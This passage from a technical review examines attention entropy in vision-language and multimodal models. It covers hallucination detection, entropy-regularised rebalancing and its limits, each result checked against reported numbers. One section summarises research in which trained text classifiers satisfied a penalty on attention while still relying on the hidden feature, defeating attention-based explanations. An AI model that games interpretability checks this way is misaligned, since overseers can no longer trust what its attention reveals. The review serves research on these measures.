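*Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (March 2026) uses an entropy measure that doesn't penalise attention to large objects. Attention spread evenly over the 100 patches of a sofa has a patch entropy of 6.64 bits, even though the model is attending to one object. The researchers used a separate image model to assign each patch to a class such as "sofa" or "dog", added up the attention for each class, and computed a normalised entropy over classes. Hallucinated objects tended to have higher class entropy, especially in the middle layers.

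For detection, they combined this entropy with the image's share of attention:

reliability = image's attention share × (1 − normalised entropy over classes)

A high score requires both substantial attention to the image and focus on few classes. A test on captions for 1,000 COCO photos compared the score with a baseline that uses only the image's attention share.

| Model | AUROC, share only | AUROC, share and entropy |
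|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.749 | 0.766 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.747 | 0.757 |

Most of the detection performance was available without entropy, which added 0.017 and 0.010. Another measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, rose by only 0.002 for each model, to 0.882 and 0.889. These values look high partly because most objects the models named were real, so even a random score would do well. Without a score for entropy alone, we can't tell how well it would detect hallucinations by itself.

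In *HALMES*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined the words leading up to each object name and measured the normalised joint entropy over all the tokens the model could attend to. The entropy was higher before hallucinated objects than before real ones, and the difference grew closer to the object name. They interpret the higher entropy as weaker focus.

Joint entropy can also rise simply because the image receives more attention, as in the earlier worked example. Hu and colleagues found that before hallucinated objects, the image received more attention in the middle and deep layers, though less in the early layers. So joint entropy may have risen without attention becoming more diffuse within the image or the text.

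Their finding about deeper layers appears to conflict with that of Li and colleagues, who associate hallucinations with less attention to the image. But the two studies measured attention at different positions, one at the words before an object's name and the other at the name itself. They also used different models and layers. At least, a large share of attention on the image doesn't reliably indicate that a caption is accurate.

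### Why the results differ

The studies measure different entropies, in different tasks.

| Study | Entropy | Task | Relationship with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Between modalities | Questions about several inputs | Higher for right answers in five of six comparisons |
| Mann and colleagues | Within the image, over patches | Mostly short-answer questions | None found |
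| Li and colleagues | Within the image, mixed with the image's share | Captions | Higher for hallucinated words |
| *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* | Within the image, over object classes | Captions | Higher for hallucinated words |
| Hu and colleagues | Joint | Captions | Higher before hallucinated words |

Correct answers can accompany both higher entropy between modalities and lower entropy within the image. Suppose a model first gives 10% of its attention to the image, spread evenly over 200 patches, and then 20%, spread evenly over only 20 patches. The between-modality entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.72 bits, while the within-image entropy falls from 7.64 to 4.32 bits. If the entropy within the text stays at 2 bits, the joint entropy rises only from 3.03 to 3.19 bits. The model is attending to the image more, and more selectively, but whether its "attention entropy" rises, falls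 or barely changes depends on which of these three entropies is measured.

Mann and colleagues and the caption studies all measure some form of attention within the image, so their disagreement needs another explanation. Entropy may indicate whether an object is present. For example, suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photo, and the object is there in half of them. The model focuses on the object when it is present, scatters its attention when it is absent, and answers 40 questions correctly in each half. Entropy would then have no correlation with correctness, because the model is right equally often with focused and scattered attention.

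However, entropy would perfectly separate the 40 correct "yes" answers from the 10 false ones. A caption contains only the equivalent of "yes" answers, since naming an object implies that it exists. Entropy could therefore detect hallucinations in captions and still fail on questions about the same objects. This account fits the published results, but none of these studies tests it. Computing the correlation separately for "yes" and "no" answers would be one way to test it.

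A difference in average entropy can be statistically significant but too small to be of much use for judging a single answer. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare, even when the papers use the same model and kind of data. On captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, a detector based only on the image's share of attention had an AUROC of 0.749 in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, while a closely related one had 0.809 in a September 2026 study, a larger difference than any gain from adding entropy.

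### Tracking attention across layers and masking the image

Wen, Chen and colleagues (September 2026) combine attention with an intervention on the image in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*. For each layer, they average the attention from a word to the image patches over all heads and rescale it to sum to 1. They then compute the KL divergence between each layer's distribution and the previous layer's, which they call drift. Drift differs from entropy because if all the attention moves from one patch to another between layers, the entropy is zero in both layers but the drift is very large.

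Hallucinated objects had more drift in the middle layers, around layers 8 to 16 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. To check whether a word depends on what the model attended to, the researchers take the attention map from the layer just before the largest drift. They grey out the 30% of the image that received the most attention, run the model again, and record how the probability of the same word changes. A small neural network, trained on labelled examples, uses the drift values and the probabilities to predict whether the object is a hallucination.

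The table gives the AUROC on COCO captions. The last column shows a separate baseline that uses only the word's original probability.

| Model | Drift only | Masking only | Both | Original probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.857 | 0.728 | 0.874 | 0.715 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.803 | 0.661 | 0.826 | 0.636 |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | 0.863 | 0.578 | 0.871 | 0.618 |

The masking detector uses the word's probability before masking as well as after. It did only slightly better than the baseline in two models and worse in the third, so masking seems to have added little information beyond the model's initial confidence. Adding masking to drift improved the AUROC by 0.008 to 0.023.

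This is the most direct evidence in these studies that correctness is a poor proxy for reliance. If correct words depended on the attended region and hallucinated words didn't, the change in probability should have distinguished them well. The test has limits, since a word may depend on patches outside the mask or on earlier words that already contain information from the image. An image of a kitchen can also make the model more likely to hallucinate a spoon, so hiding the kitchen would lower the probability of a false word.

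Masking the most attended patches gave better detection than masking random patches, the least attended patches or the centre of the image. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that attention indicates fairly well which parts of an image matter.

Drift is a much stronger signal than masking, but it depends on a trained detector that can use the whole sequence of layers. When Wen and colleagues replaced LLaVA's sequence of drift values with its average, the AUROC fell from 0.880 to 0.782, and when they used only the largest value, it fell to 0.727. Detectors also lose accuracy on unfamiliar data. One trained on yes-or-no questions from POPE reached 0.664 on another benchmark's questions about relations between objects.

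## Changing the entropy to rebalance a model

If entropy is low when a model neglects an input, raising the entropy might make the model use that input again. Several groups have tried this, either during training or by editing the attention of a trained model. Most report better scores, but few tested the model's reliance on an input by removing it.

Rebalancing is meant to fix modality collapse, a term with two meanings. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a model that combines several modalities but relies on only some of them and ignores the rest. Engineers at the online retailer Rakuten use it for a model that gives one modality a weight close to 1 for almost every input. Making the weights more even fixes the second problem by definition, but it fixes the first only if the weights control how much the model relies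 on each modality.

Chaudhuri and colleagues trace collapse to the part of the network that combines the encoded modalities, not to attention weights. In that part, noisy features of one modality can share neurons with useful features of another. The noise then cancels out the benefit of the first modality's own useful features, and the model stops relying on that modality. If they are right, giving it more weight could let in more noise as well as more information.

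### A penalty for uneven weights

*Multi-Modal Attribute Extraction for E-Commerce* (De la Comble, Dutt and colleagues, 2021) describes a Rakuten system that predicts a product's colour or material from its description and photo. One encoder turns the text into a single vector, and another does the same for the photo. A small network then computes a weight between 0 and 1 for the text, and the photo's weight is 1 minus that number. The model multiplies each vector by its weight, joins the results end to end and passes them to a linear classifier. The researchers call this "modality attention", but it uses two weights per product and no attention between tokens.

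On the material dataset, the photo's weight fell almost to zero. To prevent this, they added a penalty to the training loss, the KL divergence between the weights p and an even split q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pₘ log (pₘ / ½) = log 2 − H(p)

The penalty is log 2 minus the entropy, so reducing the penalty is the same as raising the entropy. Weights of 0.95 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.29 bits and a penalty of 0.71 bits, while equal weights have an entropy of 1 bit and no penalty.

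| Model for predicting material | F1 | Recall at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Photo only | 55.5 | 5.0 |
| Text only | 84.6 | 60.4 |
| Both, joined without weights | 85.4 | 62.5 |
| Both, weighted, no penalty | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Both, weighted, with penalty | 87.0 | 68.0 |

Without the penalty, the weighted model barely outperformed the text-only model, as expected if it ignored the photo. With the penalty, recall was 7.6 points higher than with text alone. This is decent indirect evidence that the model had begun to use the photo, but De la Comble and colleagues didn't test this by hiding the photo from the trained model.

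The penalty had less effect where the weights hadn't collapsed. F1 for colour rose from 84.3 to 84.5, and on a third dataset F1 rose from 76.2 to 76.7 while recall fell from 44.5 to 43.2. Mild penalties gave the best results. A strong enough penalty made the weights almost exactly equal for every product. This maximises entropy, but the model can no longer favour the text for one product and the photo for another, which was the reason for adding weights.

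### Entropy-regularised gating

*AECF* (Chlon, Chlon and Awada, 2025) uses a similar gate, a small network that gives each modality a weight. The model transforms each modality's features, multiplies them by the weight and adds up the results. The training loss includes the term −λH(p), where H(p) is the entropy of the gate weights p and λ sets the term's strength, so spreading the weights more evenly lowers this term. The entropy is again computed over whole-modality weights, not attention.

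The method also hides inputs at random during training, more often as training proceeds, and penalises the model for being more confident with fewer inputs. The researchers tested versions that lacked some parts of the method on captioned photos, with inputs hidden at random. The scores are the precision of the model's top label, averaged across classes.

| Version | Nothing hidden | 30% hidden | 50% hidden |
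|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no gate | 0.598 | 0.346 | 0.228 |
| No hiding during training | 0.607 | 0.444 | 0.340 |
| No entropy term | 0.611 | 0.531 | 0.443 |
| Full method | 0.628 | 0.535 | 0.440 |

The entropy term improved the score slightly when the inputs were complete and made almost no difference when some were missing. Training with missing inputs had a much larger effect. Without it, the gate's entropy collapsed to 0.12 nats (0.17 bits), so one modality had about 97% of the weight. If that version kept the entropy term, as its name suggests, the term was too weak to prevent collapse by itself.

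These scores combine cases with a missing photo and cases with a missing caption, so they don't show how much the model relied on each. A smaller test with written and spoken digits reports results for each input separately. A model with fixed equal weights scored 99.95% with both inputs, 100% with audio alone and 55.4% with the image alone. Its weights had maximum entropy for every example, yet removing the audio lowered its accuracy by about 45 points, while removing the image didn't lower it at all. The full method scored 99.1% with the image alone. These figures call for some caution because the same table lists two accuracies for a model labelled "image-only", 99.97% and 78.6%, and it's unclear how the inputs differed.

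### A robot that spreads its attention

*Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (Shikada, Osamura and colleagues, 2026) applies an entropy term to actual attention weights. The two-armed robot in the study receives camera images, a written instruction and readings of its motor currents, which indicate contact and force. A transformer processes all three through cross-attention and produces short sequences of movement commands.

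They calculate what they call the "dependence distribution" entirely from attention weights. They average the cross-attention weights over layers and heads, sum them over all reading tokens and all tokens of each modality, and divide by the total. This gives each modality's share of attention, and the entropy of these shares is the between-modality entropy. The shares can vary even though this is cross-attention, because the tokens being read come from all three modalities. The calculation doesn't involve removing an input, so "dependence" is an interpretation. An earlier part of the model also mixes image and language information, so the language share partly reflects the camera images.

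The training loss subtracted λ times the entropy of the attention shares. Training also used targeted dropout, which set all tokens of the modality with the largest attention share at the previous training step to zero in a random subset of the examples. The dropout rate rose from zero to 0.6 and returned to zero by the end of training.

Before dropout began, the entropy term alone had brought the shares to 0.29 for language, 0.37 for vision and 0.34 for the motor currents, and they were the same at the end of training. Their entropy is 1.58 bits, almost the maximum. In a comparison model with randomly chosen dropout and no entropy term, vision ended with a share of 0.95.

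The researchers then ran six tasks, such as closing a zipper and folding a towel, with five trials each. For two of the three models, they repeated the trials with all camera tokens blanked for a random 10% of the command sequences.

| Training | Successes with all inputs | Successes with intermittent vision loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Targeted dropout and entropy term | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
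| Random dropout, no entropy term | 4 of 30 | Not tested |

The entropy term may not have caused this large difference in robustness. Training also included blank camera tokens, and Chlon and colleagues' results suggest that this can matter much more than an entropy term. Shikada and colleagues trained no model with the entropy term alone. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the two measures and haven't shown that balanced attention caused the robustness.

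They also measured how abruptly the robot's commands changed when a new sequence arrived. The change was larger for sequences produced without vision than for the others, by a factor of 3.12 with ordinary training and 2.29 with the new method. The rebalanced robot's commands therefore still seemed to depend considerably on vision, though less than before. We can't tell whether its reliance on the three modalities was balanced, because the researchers never removed the instruction or the motor currents, and the cameras still worked about 90% of the time.

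More even attention may also have hurt performance. With all inputs available, the robot closed the zipper in three of five trials after ordinary training and in none after the new training. Five trials are too few to rule out chance, but the robot repeatedly failed to grasp the zipper's small pull tab, and grasping it plausibly needs precise vision.

### Layer-Aware Modality Rebalancing

Huang and colleagues change attention without retraining. Their method, Layer-Aware Modality Rebalancing (LAMR), which they are due to present at a conference in November 2026, edits the attention of emotion-recognition models while they run. It first scores each layer by the harmonic mean of Modality Entropy (ME), the entropy of the pooled attention shares, and Cross-modal Intensity (CMI), the fraction of attention that crosses from one modality to another:

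S = 2 × ME × CMI / (ME + CMI)

The harmonic mean is low if either quantity is low. With an ME of 1 and a CMI of 0.1, it is 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55. LAMR sorts the layers by this score and uses the Kneedle algorithm to find where the resulting curve bends most sharply. Layers with scores at or above that point become "integration layers", and the rest become "stabilization layers".

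In stabilization layers, LAMR adjusts unusually large or small attention weights. A weight is an outlier if it is more than 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁) below Q₁ or above Q₃, where Q₁ and Q₃ are the first and third quartiles of the layer's weights. LAMR moves each outlier 10% or 20% of the way, depending on the model, towards a local average. For example, if Q₁ is 0.0005 and Q₃ is 0.0015, any weight above 0.003 is an outlier. With a 10% adjustment and a local average of 0.001, a weight of 0.5 becomes about 0.45.

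This step is meant to balance the modalities, but it shrinks large weights regardless of whether the token belongs to the dominant modality or the neglected one, and whether it is an attention sink or an important word. Huang and colleagues also observed that layers with little cross-modal attention tend to have fairly even shares already. The layers that receive the balancing step may therefore not be the ones that most need it.

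In integration layers, LAMR compares the keys of every pair of tokens by their dot product and normalises the results into a set of mixing weights G. With A as the original attention matrix, I as the identity matrix and α as 0.1 or 0.2, the new attention is

A′ = [(1 − α) I + α G] A

Each token's new attention pattern is mostly its original one, mixed with the patterns of tokens that have similar keys. If a text token places 10% of its attention on video and those other tokens place 40% on average, giving their patterns a weight α of 0.1 raises the text token's video share to 13%.

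LAMR improved all three models on all nine datasets of the MER-UniBench benchmark. The average score rose from 53.97 to 55.68 in PandaGPT, from 62.73 to 65.49 in Emotion-LLaMA and from 71.33 to 73.01 in AffectGPT. Huang and colleagues then tested variants of the method in AffectGPT on three of the datasets.

| Version | MELD | IEMOCAP | SIMS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified AffectGPT | 52.16 | 55.50 | 86.41 | 64.69 |
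| LAMR | 53.78 | 56.17 | 88.45 | 66.13 |
| Balancing step in every layer | 53.53 | 51.11 | 83.92 | 62.85 |
| Mixing step in every layer | 47.75 | 51.23 | 81.53 | 60.17 |
| The two steps exchanged | 53.28 | 51.44 | 84.26 | 62.99 |
| Layers chosen by ME alone | 51.60 | 53.18 | 85.47 | 63.42 |
| Layers chosen by CMI alone | 52.25 | 53.62 | 83.67 | 63.18 |
| 30% of layers chosen at random for mixing | 53.99 | 51.53 | 80.44 | 61.99 |

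Every variation had a lower average than the unmodified model. Applying the balancing step everywhere lowered the average by 1.84 points, so making attention more even does not help in itself. The researchers conclude that each step must match the role of the layer. The averages support this, but on MELD, a dataset of dialogue from a television series, choosing layers at random did slightly better than LAMR. At least some of the improvement on that dataset may therefore not come from identifying the right layers.

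The changes in attention were modest. In relative terms, AffectGPT's attention to audio, the dominant modality, fell by 3.6%, while its attention to text rose by 14.9% and to video by 3.9%. If the three shares summed to 1 before and after, audio must have started with between 52% and 81% of the attention and lost two or three percentage points.

Huang and colleagues never removed or corrupted an input. Their closest test of reliance uses clips in which the modalities suggest different emotions. If LAMR made AffectGPT rely less on audio, it should help most when the video shows the true emotion. But the average of accuracy and recall rose less on those clips (1.42 points) than on clips in which the audio was right (2.38 points). Accuracy alone rose more when the video was right (0.97 points) than when the audio was (0.30 points), so the test doesn't settle whether reliance shifted.

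### When equal attention is the wrong target

All these methods treat an even split as the ideal, or at least as the direction to push the model. But if the camera is pointing at a wall, the model should mostly ignore it. Even when every input is useful, some are usually more informative than others.

*Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning* (2025) argues that a model should rely on each modality in inverse proportion to its variance, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are. Suppose two modalities give independent estimates of the same quantity, with variances of 1 and 3. Weighting them 0.75 and 0.25 gives a combined variance of 0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 3 = 0.75, the lowest possible. Equal weights give a variance of 1, a third higher. The best weights have an entropy of 0.81 bits, so a penalty that pushed the entropy to 1 bit, the value for equal weights, would make the estimate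 worse. In one of the paper's examples, the best balance was to rely on audio three times as much as on the other modality.

*PDMP* (2026) similarly argues that multimodal models often underperform because they haven't learned enough from their best-performing modality, and that balancing can make this worse. *BalanceBenchmark* (2025) measured the effect of balance using Shapley values, which reflect each modality's contribution to the output rather than attention. Reducing a large imbalance improved performance up to a point, after which performance declined. At the most balanced setting, a model could perform worse than one with no balancing.

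The right split between modalities can also change from one word to the next. In Varun Gupta and colleagues' experiments with conflicting photos and captions, a constant boost to the image lowered accuracy, while a timed boost to the relevant modality raised it. A penalty on low entropy at every step would discourage these shifts.

### Higher entropy with the same reliance

A model can learn to satisfy a penalty on its attention without changing what it relies on. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, demonstrated this with text classifiers. They chose a set of words for each task and added a term to the loss that grew with the attention on those words:

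penalty = −λ log (1 − total attention on the chosen words)

In one task, models had to identify whether a biography described a man or a woman, and the labels came directly from the pronouns. Without the penalty, BERT, a transformer for text, gave the pronouns 80.8% of its attention on average and reached 100% accuracy. Training with the penalty cut this attention to less than 0.001%, but accuracy was still 99.9%. A BERT model trained without the pronouns reached only 72.8%, so the penalised model must still have used them.

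Pruthi and colleagues found two ways models got around the penalty. In a recurrent network, information about the pronouns passed to neighbouring words before the attention step. When the researchers set the network's remaining attention to the pronouns to zero, its accuracy stayed above 99%. A simpler model could not pass information between words, and the same change lowered its accuracy to about 50%. It had learned pronoun vectors with much larger magnitudes, so it could still use the pronouns with only 0.8% of its attention on them.

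An entropy term has the same loophole. Suppose text has an attention share of 0.9 and the image 0.1, and all value vectors have a length of 1. Training could change the shares to 0.5 each while lengthening the text's value vectors to 1.8 and shortening the image's to 0.2. The between-modality entropy would rise from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, but text would still contribute 0.9 and the image 0.1. Pruthi and colleagues studied only text and penalised attention to particular words, so it is an open question whether multimodal models respond to an entropy term in this way.

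A training signal that comes from withholding an input is harder to satisfy by changing attention weights alone. To counteract collapse in audio models, *Escape the Language Prior* uses Δh, the drop in the model's uncertainty when it receives the recording, to identify the steps in an answer that need the audio. A method's name does not reliably indicate which kind of signal it uses. For instance, the "modality-entropy regularization" in *MER-DG* (2026) concerns the entropy of each encoder's representations and uses neither attention shares nor a withheld input.

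### Other causes of a better score

Moving attention can improve answers for reasons unrelated to the neglected modality. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, studied LLaVA-1.5-7B's tendency to answer "yes" regardless of the question. They divided its input into the image, the user's question and the "system" tokens that precede both. Earlier studies found that these system tokens can receive more than 70% of the attention.

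In the last eight of the model's 32 layers, they removed all attention to the system tokens and divided it between the image and the question in proportion to their original shares. For example, shares of 0.70 for the system tokens, 0.20 for the image and 0.10 for the question would become 0, 0.67 and 0.33. The entropy over all three groups would fall from 1.16 to 0.92 bits, but the entropy of the split between the image and the question would stay at 0.92 bits, because the image still gets twice as much attention as the question.

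This change reduced the bias towards "yes" on all six benchmarks and improved accuracy on five. The benchmarks contain pairs of prompts that differ slightly in the image or the question and have opposite answers. On Winoground, which tests whether models notice word order in captions, the share of pairs with both answers correct more than doubled. A model must change its answer with the input to get both right, so this is some evidence that it relied more on whatever differs within the pair. This reliance seems to have increased without any change in the balance of attention between image and question.

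Chan and colleagues also moved attention to one part of the input at a time. Moving it from the system tokens to the question generally helped more than moving it from the system tokens to the image, and moving it from the question to the image helped least. Researchers who only increased attention to the image and found that accuracy improved could easily have concluded that too little attention to the image was the whole problem.

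To find out whether an entropy term changes reliance, researchers could train four versions of the same model: with the term, with dropout, with both and with neither. They could then run a permutation test on each modality. Swapped inputs would be fairer than blank tokens, because the two versions with dropout would already have been trained on blanks. Shikada and colleagues plan to separate their two measures in future work, and their robot is a good candidate for this test because the entropy term alone made its attention almost perfectly even.
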